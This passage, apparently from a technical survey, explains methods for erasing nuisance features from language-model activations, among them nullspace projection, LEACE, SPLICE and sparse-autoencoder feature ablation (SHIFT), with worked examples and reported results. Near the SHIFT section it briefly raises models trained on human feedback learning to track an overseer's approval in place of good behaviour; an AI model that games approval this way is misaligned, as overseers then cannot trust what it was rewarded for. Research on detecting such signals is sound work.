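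Projection spared the classifiers of real text at κ = 0.5, which suggests that the correlation in the probe's data caused most of the damage to those classifiers. The artificial sentences are an exception, and they show that balancing the labels does not guarantee that projection is harmless. The four points also have a κ of 0.5.

Freezing the last layer makes the test harder than the procedure of Ravfogel and colleagues, who retrain it. Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on MultiNLI, the race data and the artificial sentences, retraining the last layer after every projection. Accuracy fell less, but still by more than 20% on all three datasets when κ was above 0.8.

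Stopping the projections as soon as main-task accuracy begins to fall can preserve accuracy but leave a classifier that relies more on the nuisance feature than the original did. The first projection had this effect on the four points. The researchers also tested this stopping rule on the artificial sentences, where they could change the length alone. At κ = 0.8, the frozen classifier's accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length moved its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had ignored length at the start. With retraining, accuracy dropped about two rounds later, and the effect of length was about 10 points.

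For adversarial training, they tried a range of values of λ and kept the one that reduced the spuriousness score most without hurting the main task. On MultiNLI, this lowered the score at every κ but left it well above zero. On the Twitter datasets, it made no significant difference. The adversary's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off near κ, and accuracy at that level can't be used to tell whether any of the nuisance feature is left.

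Another experiment started adversarial training from a classifier that hardly used the nuisance feature, having first learned from data with κ = 0.5. Adversarial training on correlated data then raised its spuriousness score, both on MultiNLI and on the artificial sentences with noisy labels. On MultiNLI, the correlated data alone could explain the rise, because ordinary training on it also produces a classifier that uses negation. The artificial sentences give better evidence that adversarial training caused the rise. With 10% or 30% label noise, ordinary training on the same data kept the score at zero, while adversarial training raised it. Without noise, neither method raised it. More dropout, which switches off random entries during training, reduced the problem.

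### False positives in amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues used INLP to test whether BERT relies on a given property, a method known as amnesic probing. They took a drop in accuracy after the projections as evidence that BERT had been using the removed property. This inference depends on the projections having removed the property and little else.

Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers are counterexamples to this assumption. None of them used the nuisance feature, yet their accuracy fell after the projections, so amnesic probing would have led to the conclusion that they all did. In the four-point example, the clean classifier goes from four correct answers to two correct and two undecided, and a researcher who saw only the accuracy would conclude that it had relied on the nuisance feature.

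Collateral damage mainly makes the removed property look more important than it is. It can't explain a result where accuracy doesn't fall, so it doesn't undermine the finding that BERT's predictions don't depend on phrase boundaries in its final activations, though the removal may have been incomplete. The large fall after the removal of part-of-speech information is harder to interpret, because part of speech is correlated with much else that helps predict a word, and the probes may have removed some of that too.

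Elazar and colleagues' comparison with random directions answers the concern that deleting many directions might do harm by itself. It doesn't answer Kumar and colleagues' objection, because a random direction seldom lines up with the task feature, whereas training a probe on correlated data shifts its direction towards that feature.

A second control in the same work gives the model back the property's true value after the projections and checks whether performance recovers. This check can also mislead when the correlation is strong. Suppose the projections have destroyed a classifier's whole task feature at κ = 0.9, leaving it at 50% accuracy. Given the true nuisance label and some retraining, the classifier can reach 90% by predicting that label. The recovery would wrongly suggest that the projections had removed only the nuisance feature.

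### Training the probe within one class

Ravfogel and colleagues noticed part of the problem in 2020: gender may be unpredictable across a whole set of biographies but still predictable among the nurses alone. For classification, they therefore changed the first step so that in each round the probe learns only from examples of one randomly chosen main-task class.

This change solves the four-point example. The two texts with a positive task label, (1, 1) and (1, −3), have the same task coordinate, so it can't help the probe. The max-margin probe, which now needs a constant term, finds the direction (0, 1), as does a probe trained on the other two texts. Projecting out this direction removes the nuisance and leaves the task coordinate unchanged. Guarding within classes also avoids the limit of 1.5 − κ, since it permits a classifier that is always right. Kumar and colleagues don't mention this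 refinement in their description of the method, and their probes' accuracy rises with κ, as it would if the probes learned from both classes together. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the basic method than against the refined one.

The refined method still had a cost in Ravfogel and colleagues' own test. They predicted the sentiment of tweets and varied the share of happy tweets in African American English. Half of all tweets were in this dialect, so the share equals κ. The gap is the difference between the two dialect groups in how often the classifier recognised a sentiment correctly:

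| κ | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A successful removal should lower accuracy somewhat, because the classifier had benefited from the correlation. But a classifier that ignores dialect should score about as well at κ = 0.8 as at κ = 0.5, or roughly 75%. This one scored 67%, which suggests that it lacked sentiment information that would have added about eight points. The projections may have removed that information. For example, if the happy tweets in one dialect were also more emphatic, a probe could use emphasis to detect dialect even within a class. The hidden layer was also trained on correlated data, so it may have learned less about sentiment in the first place.

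Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 probes on BERT's activations for biographies covering all 28 occupations. If they removed one direction per probe, they removed well over a third of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095. With simple word counts instead of BERT, the gap also shrank considerably, but accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%, so removal doesn't always reduce accuracy. The weights of the gender words "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, but the weights of some words with no apparent link to gender also changed a lot, which Ravfogel and colleagues attributed to possible spurious correlations.

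### Fewer projections and nonlinear probes

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes another repair, a single projection that removes the direction between the average vectors of the two groups. In tests on gender in word vectors, this hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the words' nearest neighbours less. INLP did better on a test of stereotyped word associations. The study attributes little of this advantage to more thorough removal, because most of INLP's effects appeared only after it had already hidden gender from linear classifiers.

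Averages don't depend on which points lie near the boundary. In the four-point example, the two nuisance groups have averages of (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the difference points along (0, 1) and the projection removes only the nuisance feature. But if both features are ±1 and κ is 0.9, the averages are (0.8, 1) and (−0.8, −1), and the projection removes a direction that is almost half task feature. Using averages therefore fixes the margin problem but not the problem caused by κ, unless the researcher computes them within each task class.

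*Shielded Representations* (2023) answers the objection that repeated projection shrinks the activations to nothing. It replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and moves each vector towards the surface on which the network is undecided. The loss that guides the move is

½ ( log p − log(1 − p) )²

where p is the network's probability for the correct nuisance label. It is zero at p = 0.5 and grows with the network's confidence, so the vectors that reveal the nuisance most clearly move furthest. The method doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, and it can remove information that linear probes miss. But a neural network trained on correlated data can use the task feature as readily as a linear probe can. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every method that relies on a probe will have similar failures, and nothing in this change addresses that.

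They propose a simple check for any removal method, which is to apply it to a clean classifier and see whether the classifier then uses the nuisance feature. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) evaluate interventions on activations more generally. They measure how completely an intervention changes the target property and how selectively it leaves other properties alone, and combine the two in a single reliability score. Every method they tested showed a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity. Methods that try to erase a property, as INLP does, were almost always far less complete than methods that change its value to a different one. An amnesic probe can therefore leave some of the property in place and also damage other properties.

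### Projecting out a feature that the task needs

Better probes can't help if the task depends on the feature being removed. Joshi and colleagues compared removing word overlap, a feature the task needs, with removing the irrelevant "!!". They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on subsampled versions of MultiNLI. They trained both the probes and the task classifiers on balanced data, so κ can't explain the outcome, though it could in most of Kumar and colleagues' tests.

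They then applied INLP and tracked, over its rounds, the accuracy of a probe for the feature and the accuracy of a task classifier retrained on the projected activations. For word overlap, the probe's accuracy fell substantially only after about 300 rounds, and the task accuracy fell sharply at about the same time. Removing "!!" hardly changed the task accuracy.

These task accuracies are for the minority group, such as non-entailments with high overlap, which debiasing is meant to help but which lost the most accuracy from the projections. A hypothesis can contain all the premise's words and still not follow from it. To detect this, a classifier has to combine the overlap with word order and grammar, and the projections destroy that combination along with the overlap.

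Some of the damage could come from the number of directions deleted. The comparison with "!!" makes this less likely to explain all of it, but the control is imperfect. Once the few directions that encode "!!" are gone, later probes have nothing left to detect, so the further directions deleted may matter little, while the probes for overlap continue to pick out directions that are used for the task. Deleting the same number of random directions would have helped separate the effect of how many directions were deleted from the effect of which ones were.

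## Linear erasure and protecting the task feature

Nullspace projection takes many rounds because each probe finds only one direction, and removing a badly chosen direction also removes part of the task feature. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rounds with a single calculation. The method, least-squares concept erasure, prevents linear classifiers from detecting a property while changing the activations as little as possible. Like other methods based on averages, LEACE avoids the margin problem, but it can still remove part of a correlated task feature and make what remains depend on the nuisance.

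### Equal averages and zero covariance

The activations linearly guard a nuisance label if no linear classifier predicts it with a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. This has to hold for every convex loss, a class that includes the logistic loss. Belrose and colleagues proved that two simpler conditions are each equivalent to this one:

- The average activation vector is the same for every value of the nuisance.
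- Every entry of the activations has zero covariance with the nuisance label.

If the nuisance groups have the same average activations, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant does. Replacing each text's activations with its group's average can't raise the classifier's average loss, because the loss is convex, and when the averages are equal, every text then gets the same score. If the averages differ, we can improve on the best constant prediction by moving the weights slightly from zero in the direction of the difference, which lowers the logistic loss.

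The definition is about loss, so it doesn't rule out high accuracy. Suppose an entry is 0 for every text without a negation word. For texts with one, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. The average is 0 in both groups, so logistic regression gives the entry zero weight. Yet a threshold set by hand at 0.5 would detect negation with 95% accuracy if the groups were the same size. The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute the averages, since the averages for new texts will differ slightly.

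### The smallest change that guards the nuisance

Let a be the activation vector, m its average and Σ its covariance matrix. Let c be the covariance of the activations with the nuisance, which for a binary nuisance points along the difference between the two group averages. LEACE then computes

r(a) = a − s(a) c,  where s(a) = c · Σ⁻¹(a − m) / (c · Σ⁻¹c)

Up to scale, s(a) is the best linear prediction of the nuisance from the activations. LEACE subtracts that multiple of c from each text.

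Earlier methods used orthogonal projections, which move each point to the nearest point with no component along c. Belrose and colleagues noticed that guardedness requires a projection to send c to zero but doesn't require it to be orthogonal, so the subspace where the points land can be chosen. LEACE uses the subspace that minimises the average squared change to the points, and for a binary nuisance it removes only one dimension.

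### Erasure with two correlated features

Suppose the activations are just (y, z), where y is the task feature and z the nuisance feature. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. To erase z, LEACE uses c = (0.8, 1) and s(a) = z, which gives

(y, z) → (y − 0.8z, 0)

The new first coordinate, y − 0.8z, is uncorrelated with z because 0.8z is the part of y that z predicts. But with y fixed, moving z from −1 to 1 lowers this coordinate by 1.6, while it would not change the original one. A text with y = 0.5 and z = 1 ends up at −0.3, on the wrong side of zero.

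If y and z are normally distributed and the two labels are their signs, the labels agree for 80% of texts. A classifier that uses the sign of y − 0.8z is right 70% of the time, which is the limit of 1.5 − κ for guarded activations. It correctly classifies every text with conflicting signs but only 63% of those with matching signs. In 2024, Holstege and colleagues saw a similar reversal on real data. After LEACE, classifiers did much worse on the majority groups than on the minority groups.

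Erasure can instead target the change in the activations when z changes and y doesn't. That change lies along (0, 1), so removing it doesn't change y. An orthogonal projection returns (y, 0), while the least-distorting projection returns (y, 0.8y). Neither output depends on z when y is fixed. However, y still predicts the sign of z with 80% accuracy, so this erasure doesn't achieve linear guardedness.

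### Which causal graph favours which target

The choice depends on why y and z are correlated. If z influences y, we can write y = 0.8z + u, where u is independent of z. This could happen if the encoder's contradiction coordinate rises whenever the encoder reads a negation word. Changing z from −1 to 1 then raises y by 1.6 but doesn't change u. LEACE subtracts 0.8z from y, which removes exactly the nuisance's contribution and leaves u.

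If a shared cause influences both features, or if y influences z, changing z directly doesn't change y. In these cases y is already invariant to the nuisance feature z, and subtracting 0.8z would make it depend on z. All three causal graphs can produce the same correlation of 0.8, so we can't tell which target is right from the activations alone. Veitch and colleagues draw a related distinction between classifier outputs that are independent of the nuisance feature overall and outputs that are independent of it within each label.

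### Holding the task label fixed

Researchers don't observe y directly in real activations, so they hold the task label fixed instead. Klein's erased probes removed the average nuisance difference within each task class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a variant of LEACE that removes the covariance between the activations and the nuisance within each task label, and otherwise changes the activations as little as possible. For binary labels, this requires removing up to two directions.

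They also proved that correlated labels force a choice between the two targets. The activations' covariance with the nuisance splits into two parts:

overall covariance = average covariance within the task labels + q(1 − q) × (difference in average activations between the task classes) × (difference in nuisance rate between the task classes)

Here q is the share of positive task labels. LEACE makes the left side zero. If the classes still have different average activations and different nuisance rates, the last term isn't zero, so the covariance within the labels must cancel it. Activations that keep a linear task signal therefore can't have zero covariance with a task-correlated nuisance both overall and within each label.

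The clearest test used chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the nuisance feature was a chest tube, which is used to treat it. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, while the variant kept it at 0.865. After LEACE, collapsed lungs were harder to detect in images with a tube than in those without, consistent with the negative coefficient in −0.8z. On 85 pairs of facial attributes in photographs, the variant had an advantage only where the two attributes were strongly associated. Over all the pairs, the advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

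Texts with the same label can still differ in the task feature, though. In the (y, z) example, a positive task label means that y is above zero. Among texts with that label, those with positive z have an average y of 0.90 and those with negative z an average of 0.39, because the two features remain correlated within the class. The method therefore removes the difference (0.51, 1.29) instead of a multiple of (0, 1). What remains is y − 0.40z, which still falls by about 0.8 when z moves from −1 to 1, so conditioning on the label only halves the error.

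Conditioning would work perfectly if the label were the shared cause of y and z, since the two would be independent among texts with the same label. Otherwise, the remaining correlation between them biases the estimate. Edited texts such as CEBaB's avoid this problem because comparing two texts that differ only in the nuisance directly gives the change at fixed y.

### LEACE on real text

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from the final activations of a frozen BERT model on the Bias in Bios dataset, after which logistic regression could no longer predict gender from them. Occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised an occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158. The refitted classifier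 probably learned to use gender differences that remained within occupations.

LEACE also changes the results of amnesic probing. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT by deleting 17 dimensions, whereas twenty rounds of nullspace projection deleted 360 dimensions and still left the tags partly predictable. Nullspace projection damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6, while LEACE did little damage before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. The peak at layer 6 may therefore reflect the number of deleted dimensions more than any use of part of speech.

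Each LEACE erasure does so little damage that the method can be applied at every layer of a language model, starting from the first and recomputing the activations along the way. Erasing part of speech this way from LLaMA 7B raised the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text from 0.69 to 1.73 (fewer is better), while deleting random directions had no effect. SAL, an earlier method that removes the same kind of information with an orthogonal projection, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 bits needed by a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. An experiment with only SAL would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech.

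LEACE also probably damaged information other than part of speech in the two largest Pythia models. It left them at 3.57 and 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 of the corresponding frequency baseline, which ignores context. Losing only part of speech seems unlikely to have that effect.

### SPLICE and the covariance with the task

LEACE protects the activations as a whole but doesn't know which parts the task needs. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, added a second constraint. Their method, SPLICE, is the least-distorting linear map P that satisfies

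P · Cov(a, nuisance) = 0  and  P · Cov(a, task) = Cov(a, task)

The first constraint is linear guardedness. The second keeps every entry's covariance with the task label exactly as it was. Both can hold as long as the two covariance vectors don't point along the same line. (Holstege and colleagues call the method SPLINCE in the published version.)

In the example, the covariance with the nuisance is (0.8, 1) and the covariance with the task feature is (1, 0.8). SPLICE returns

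(y, z) → (y − 0.8z)/0.36 × (1, 0.8)

The factor 0.36 is the covariance of y − 0.8z with y. Dividing by it restores the first coordinate's covariance with y to 1. But SPLICE does this by stretching the same mixture that LEACE keeps, so the dependence on z grows as well:

| Method | Output | Average squared change | First coordinate's covariance with y | Change in first coordinate when z moves from −1 to 1 |
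|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | (y − 0.8z) × (0.61, −0.49) | 1.78 | 0.22 | −0.98 |
| LEACE | (y − 0.8z) × (1, 0) | 1.64 | 0.36 | −1.60 |
| SPLICE | (y − 0.8z) × (2.78, 2.22) | 4.56 | 1 | −4.44 |
| Removal at fixed y | y × (1, 0.8) | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |

The covariance constraint therefore protects the size of the task signal but not its purity. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a short geometric proof that any linear map that keeps one direction and deletes another must lengthen some vector by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. The two covariance vectors in the example have a cosine of 0.976, which gives a minimum factor of 4.6, and SPLICE stretches by exactly that much. At the cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 that Klein measured between food and service, the minimum would be only 1.3 to 1.8.

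### Why refitting can erase the difference between methods

Each of the first three rows of the table contains only a multiple of y − 0.8z. A last layer with a weight of 1 on LEACE's first coordinate gives the same scores as one with a weight of 0.36 on SPLICE's first coordinate.

Holstege and colleagues proved this in general. The kernel of a projection is the set of vectors that it sends to zero. If two projections have the same kernel, an invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of the other, so any weights for the first have an equivalent set for the second. Refitting the last layer without a weight penalty, using a loss with a unique minimum, therefore gives the same predictions for every text with either projection. SAL, LEACE and SPLICE have the same kernel, so under these conditions the choice between them does not affect the predictions.

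The choice between SPLICE and LEACE can matter when the refitted last layer has a penalty on large weights. In the example, SPLICE's output has nearly 13 times the variance of LEACE's, so the layer can use it with smaller weights and incurs a smaller penalty. The choice can also matter when nobody refits the last layer, which is the usual case for a large language model.

Holstege and colleagues tested the first situation on Bias in Bios by fine-tuning BERT to recognise professors, with gender as the nuisance. They varied κ in the training data and tested on data without the correlation. At κ = 0.9, LEACE kept only 7% of the task covariance, measured by its squared length, and SAL kept 0.1%. SPLICE had the highest average and worst-group accuracy when the correlation was strong. It also did best on toxic comments, where the nuisance was the comment's language. As they weakened the penalty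 on Bias in Bios, the differences between the methods vanished, as the theorem implies.

On the full dataset of 28 occupations, SPLICE had no clear advantage over LEACE. Without refitting, both methods lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 81.1%, while SAL lowered it to 78.4%. After refitting, all three were statistically indistinguishable. Holstege and colleagues suggest that the link between gender and occupation may be too weak across the full set for the choice of method to matter.

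### Factual and stereotyped gender in Llama

For the second situation, the researchers erased stereotypes from the last layer of three Llama models and left the rest of each model unchanged. They used occupations that each had two scores. The factual score measures how strongly a word implies a man by definition, so it is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". The stereotype score is high for "plumber" and low for "nurse", although neither word specifies a gender.

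The models continued prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". A regression then estimated how much each score affected the odds of "he" rather than "she" as the next word, on test prompts where the two scores were uncorrelated. The table shows the factor by which these odds grow when the factual score rises by one unit:

| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
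| Llama 2 13B | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual effect than the other methods in every model. In the two Llama 2 models, however, it made the effect more than 50% stronger, whereas a method that only protected the task feature would have left the factor near 15.71 and 20.20. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE reduced the factor by about 30%, even though it exactly preserved the covariance on the data it was fitted to.

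The corresponding factor for the stereotype score was between 3.59 and 3.98 before erasure and between 0.79 and 0.88 after, with every erasure method. A factor below 1 means that a more stereotypically male occupation now makes "he" slightly less likely. The error is in the same direction as in the (y, z) example, where the erased coordinate falls as z rises.

Another test measured whether the model could identify which of two occupations in a sentence a pronoun referred to. In one sentence, a mechanic gives a clerk a present "because he won the lottery". SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other methods in two of the three models, especially where the correct answer went against gender stereotypes.

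Applying SPLICE to several layers was much less reliable. On the pronoun test, Llama 2 7B's accuracy dropped as Holstege and colleagues added earlier layers. They suspect this happened because there are 40 possible occupations, so SPLICE has to preserve covariance in many directions. On the "he" or "she" test, the factual factor was 37.94 with SPLICE in the last three layers, 15.09 in the last five and 78.17 in the last nine. With LEACE in the same layers, it was 14.30, 14.35 and 26.12. Preserving a feature's covariance at each layer doesn't keep its effect on the output constant, because the later layers process the stretched activations in ways that the constraint doesn't account for. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

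### Estimating both features together

Joint subspace estimation, which Holstege and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives up linear guardedness to protect the task feature. It estimates two sets of directions in the activations, one for the nuisance feature and one for the task feature, and requires every direction in one set to be perpendicular to every direction in the other. It then removes only the nuisance directions.

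The basic step fits two logistic regressions at once:

minimise (loss for the nuisance label + loss for the task label) subject to w_nuisance · w_task = 0

One pair of directions may not separate the features completely, so the method repeats the step in two nested loops. The inner loop keeps removing task directions from a copy of the activations until it finds no more. The method then finds a nuisance direction in what remains, which is perpendicular to all the removed task directions. The outer loop removes this nuisance direction from the original activations and starts again.

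Joint subspace estimation removes a nuisance direction only if it passes two statistical tests. The direction must predict the nuisance label better than always guessing the most common value, and it must predict the nuisance label better than it predicts the task label. Nullspace projection uses only a version of the first test, which isn't enough in the (y, z) example. After z is removed, the remaining coordinate y still predicts the nuisance label with 80% accuracy, so nullspace projection would remove y as well. Joint subspace estimation stops because y predicts the task label even better.

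Holstege and colleagues simulated almost this example, adding 18 noise coordinates and noisy labels. Their method found a single nuisance direction and preserved the task feature, while nullspace projection removed both features. After LEACE, a regression could still partly reconstruct the nuisance feature on test data where the two features were uncorrelated, as expected if LEACE's output contains y − 0.8z.

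They then trained a BERT classifier on MultiNLI pairs whose hypotheses did not end in "!!". To estimate which directions to remove, they used data in which "!!" was correlated with the label. Only joint subspace estimation caused no loss of accuracy. The other methods, including LEACE, reduced accuracy more as the correlation grew.

The advantage disappeared when Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the correlated data and tested it on pairs without the correlation. Joint subspace estimation then did only about as well as LEACE, although it had beaten LEACE on two image datasets. They suspect that fine-tuning makes the two features overlap in BERT's activations. This seems plausible, since the method assumes perpendicular directions and can at best separate the parts of the features that don't overlap. The clean classifier is also the easier case, because nothing in its training favored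 merging "!!" with contradiction. Neither test shows whether the method would work for negation, a feature the task needs.

### Removing source and language from document embeddings

LEACE works best when the nuisance is only weakly correlated with the content. In the example, LEACE and removal at fixed y both output (y, 0) when the correlation is 0, so there is no need to choose between the two targets.

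Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tested a case close to this ideal. Search systems find documents with similar content by comparing their embeddings, which are activation vectors that each represent a whole document. But documents in the same language or from the same source often have similar embeddings regardless of their content. The researchers used LEACE to erase the language or source from the embeddings, and their analysis assumes that these are uncorrelated with the content.

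One collection contained summaries of Swiss court decisions in German, French and Italian. Given a German or French summary, the system had to find the summary of the same case in the other language. With the embedding model E5-base, the erasure raised the share of searches that ranked the right summary first from 17.8% to 74.8%. Erasing the source also improved the grouping of bills, newspaper articles and executive orders by topic. With one small model, the share of bills and newspaper articles that belonged to the main topic of their group rose from 38% to 55%.

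The erasure didn't lower performance on other search and similarity benchmarks, including ones from unrelated collections. It helped most when a single direction accounted for much of the variation in the embeddings, as language did for the court summaries. In that case the nuisance feature is large, one-dimensional and roughly balanced across topics, so deleting it does very little harm.

The method needs a label for every document and enough documents per label. Fan and colleagues erased the source from English news articles from dozens of outlets, some with only a handful of articles, and search didn't improve. They also note that an earlier study of multilingual search got mixed results from LEACE. If some sources covered only certain topics, erasing the source would also erase part of the topic, as in the (y, z) example.

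### What nonlinear classifiers still recover

Two nuisance groups with equal average activations can still differ in other ways, such as how widely their activations spread. In He and colleagues' tests on photographs of faces, a linear classifier given new images after LEACE detected the erased attribute with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.55, while a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. A linear last layer applied directly to the erased activations can't use most of this remaining information, but when the erasure is done at a middle layer, the layers after it are nonlinear and can.

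*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) therefore matches the whole distributions of the nuisance groups. Its method learns an orthogonal projection that minimises the MMD between the groups, the distance Veitch and colleagues used as a training penalty. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Running LEACE first improved the results, because matching distributions alone handled strong linear signals poorly.

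On Bias in Bios, they compared it with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, using neural networks to predict both gender and occupation from BERT's activations:

| Activations | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 768 dimensions | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
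| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, so all of these methods hid gender well. But they lowered occupation accuracy by 14 to 29 points, compared with two points for LEACE in Belrose and colleagues' test.

Erasure reduced task accuracy much less on tweets in which the author's dialect and the sentiment were uncorrelated. FaRM and KRaM lowered the accuracy of predicting dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, close to chance, while accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method did somewhat worse, with 57.2% on dialect and 70.2% on sentiment. The datasets differ in other ways, but one would expect this contrast if much of the loss on Bias in Bios came from the correlation between gender and occupation. In a simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*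 (2026), features independent of the erased property stayed almost perfectly recoverable, while a feature correlated with it became steadily harder to recover as the correlation grew.

A stronger eraser can't avoid this conflict. He et al. proved that if the task and nuisance labels are correlated, activations that are fully independent of the nuisance but still informative about the task must reveal something about the nuisance among texts with the same task label. This can happen even without a correlation. In Fawkes and Evans's example, the output records only whether the nuisance matches an independent coin flip. If that coin flip is the task label, the output and the label together determine the nuisance exactly.

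## Switching off individual learned features

Erasure methods need a nuisance label for every text, and the nuisance labels must sometimes differ from the task labels. If κ = 1, the two sets of labels are identical, so erasing whatever predicts the nuisance label also erases whatever predicts the task label. Another approach splits the activations into many learned features without using labels. A person then inspects the features that affect the classifier and switches off those that are irrelevant to the task.

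### Sparse autoencoders

Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on a truth probe used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

x = f₁(x) v₁ + f₂(x) v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how active it is for the input x. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the size of ε(x) plus a penalty on the total activity, which keeps most features at zero for any given input. Training needs only ordinary text, and Marks and colleagues used about 2 billion tokens of it. They learned 64 times as many features as the activations have entries, and their autoencoders failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance.

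Ideally, a person can recognise what each feature responds to, which is rarely possible for a single entry of the activations. Switching a feature off means setting fᵢ to zero and leaving everything else, including ε, unchanged.

### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used such features to correct a classifier in a method they call SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses in Bias in Bios. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. The procedure then has four steps:

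1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's output on the training data.
2. Inspect the features with large effects and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant ones inside the language model.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

For the first step, let m be the classifier's loss on a text, −log of the probability it gives the correct label. The effect of a feature is

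effect = m(with fᵢ set to 0) − m(unchanged)

A positive effect means the feature was helping. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they approximated the effect by multiplying −fᵢ by the average slope of m between the feature's actual value and zero. This left 67 features.

For each of the 67 features, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most and checked which next words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant to the task, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

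They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The last column below follows from the first two, because a prediction for a male nurse or a female professor matches either the occupation or the gender but never both:

| Classifier | Predictions matching occupation | Predictions matching gender | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on male nurses and female professors |
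|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 24.5% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| Switched off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 93.6% |

The original classifier followed gender in about three quarters of the conflict cases. Switching off the features fixed most of these errors, and retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The retraining used only male professors and female nurses, so it could have restored the reliance on gender if enough gender information had remained.

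To check the human judgements, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data's gender labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Switching those off gave an occupation accuracy of 88.5%, the same as switching off the features people had chosen. Switching off 55 single entries of the activations, chosen in the same way, gave only 75.5%, and people couldn't interpret the entries well enough to choose among them.

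### Learning without minority examples

Suppose activations have two coordinates, (occupation, gender), and every training text is at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all classify these texts perfectly, so the training labels give no reason to prefer (1, 0), which uses only occupation. LEACE can't help, because the activations have the same covariance with both labels, and removing the covariance with gender moves every text to (0, 0). Estimating the gender direction within one occupation doesn't work either, because gender doesn't vary there.

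The sparse autoencoder, however, was trained on general text, in which gender and occupation vary separately, so it may have learned the two axes. If it has, a person who knows that gender shouldn't count can recognise the second axis as gender and switch it off. This moves a new text from (1, −1) to (1, 0), which the weights (1, 1) classify correctly.

Marks and colleagues argue that this approach suits the problem better than searching for weak correlations, because a signal can be unintended no matter how well it predicts the label. They also have in mind language models trained on human feedback, where an overseer's approval may predict the reward just as well as good behaviour does.

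Their experiment is a favourable test in some respects. The researchers built the correlation themselves, so they knew to look for gender, although the method doesn't require that knowledge. Gender is also irrelevant to this task, whereas negation is relevant to MultiNLI, so an inspector who recognised a negation feature in a MultiNLI classifier couldn't simply switch it off.

### Removing directions during training

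SHIFT corrects a classifier that has already learned to use an irrelevant feature. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) instead remove the unwanted directions while the model is learning. They identify candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds directions of high variance, and a person or a language model interprets them. They then fine-tune the model with the chosen directions projected out of its activations.

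With the projection in place, the gradient for the last layer's weights has no component along a removed direction, so training never increases the weight on that direction. If the encoder is frozen, this is equivalent to SHIFT's last two steps. The methods differ when the encoder is also trained, because the model then has to learn the task without the unwanted directions from the start. It could still learn to encode the same irrelevant feature along another direction.

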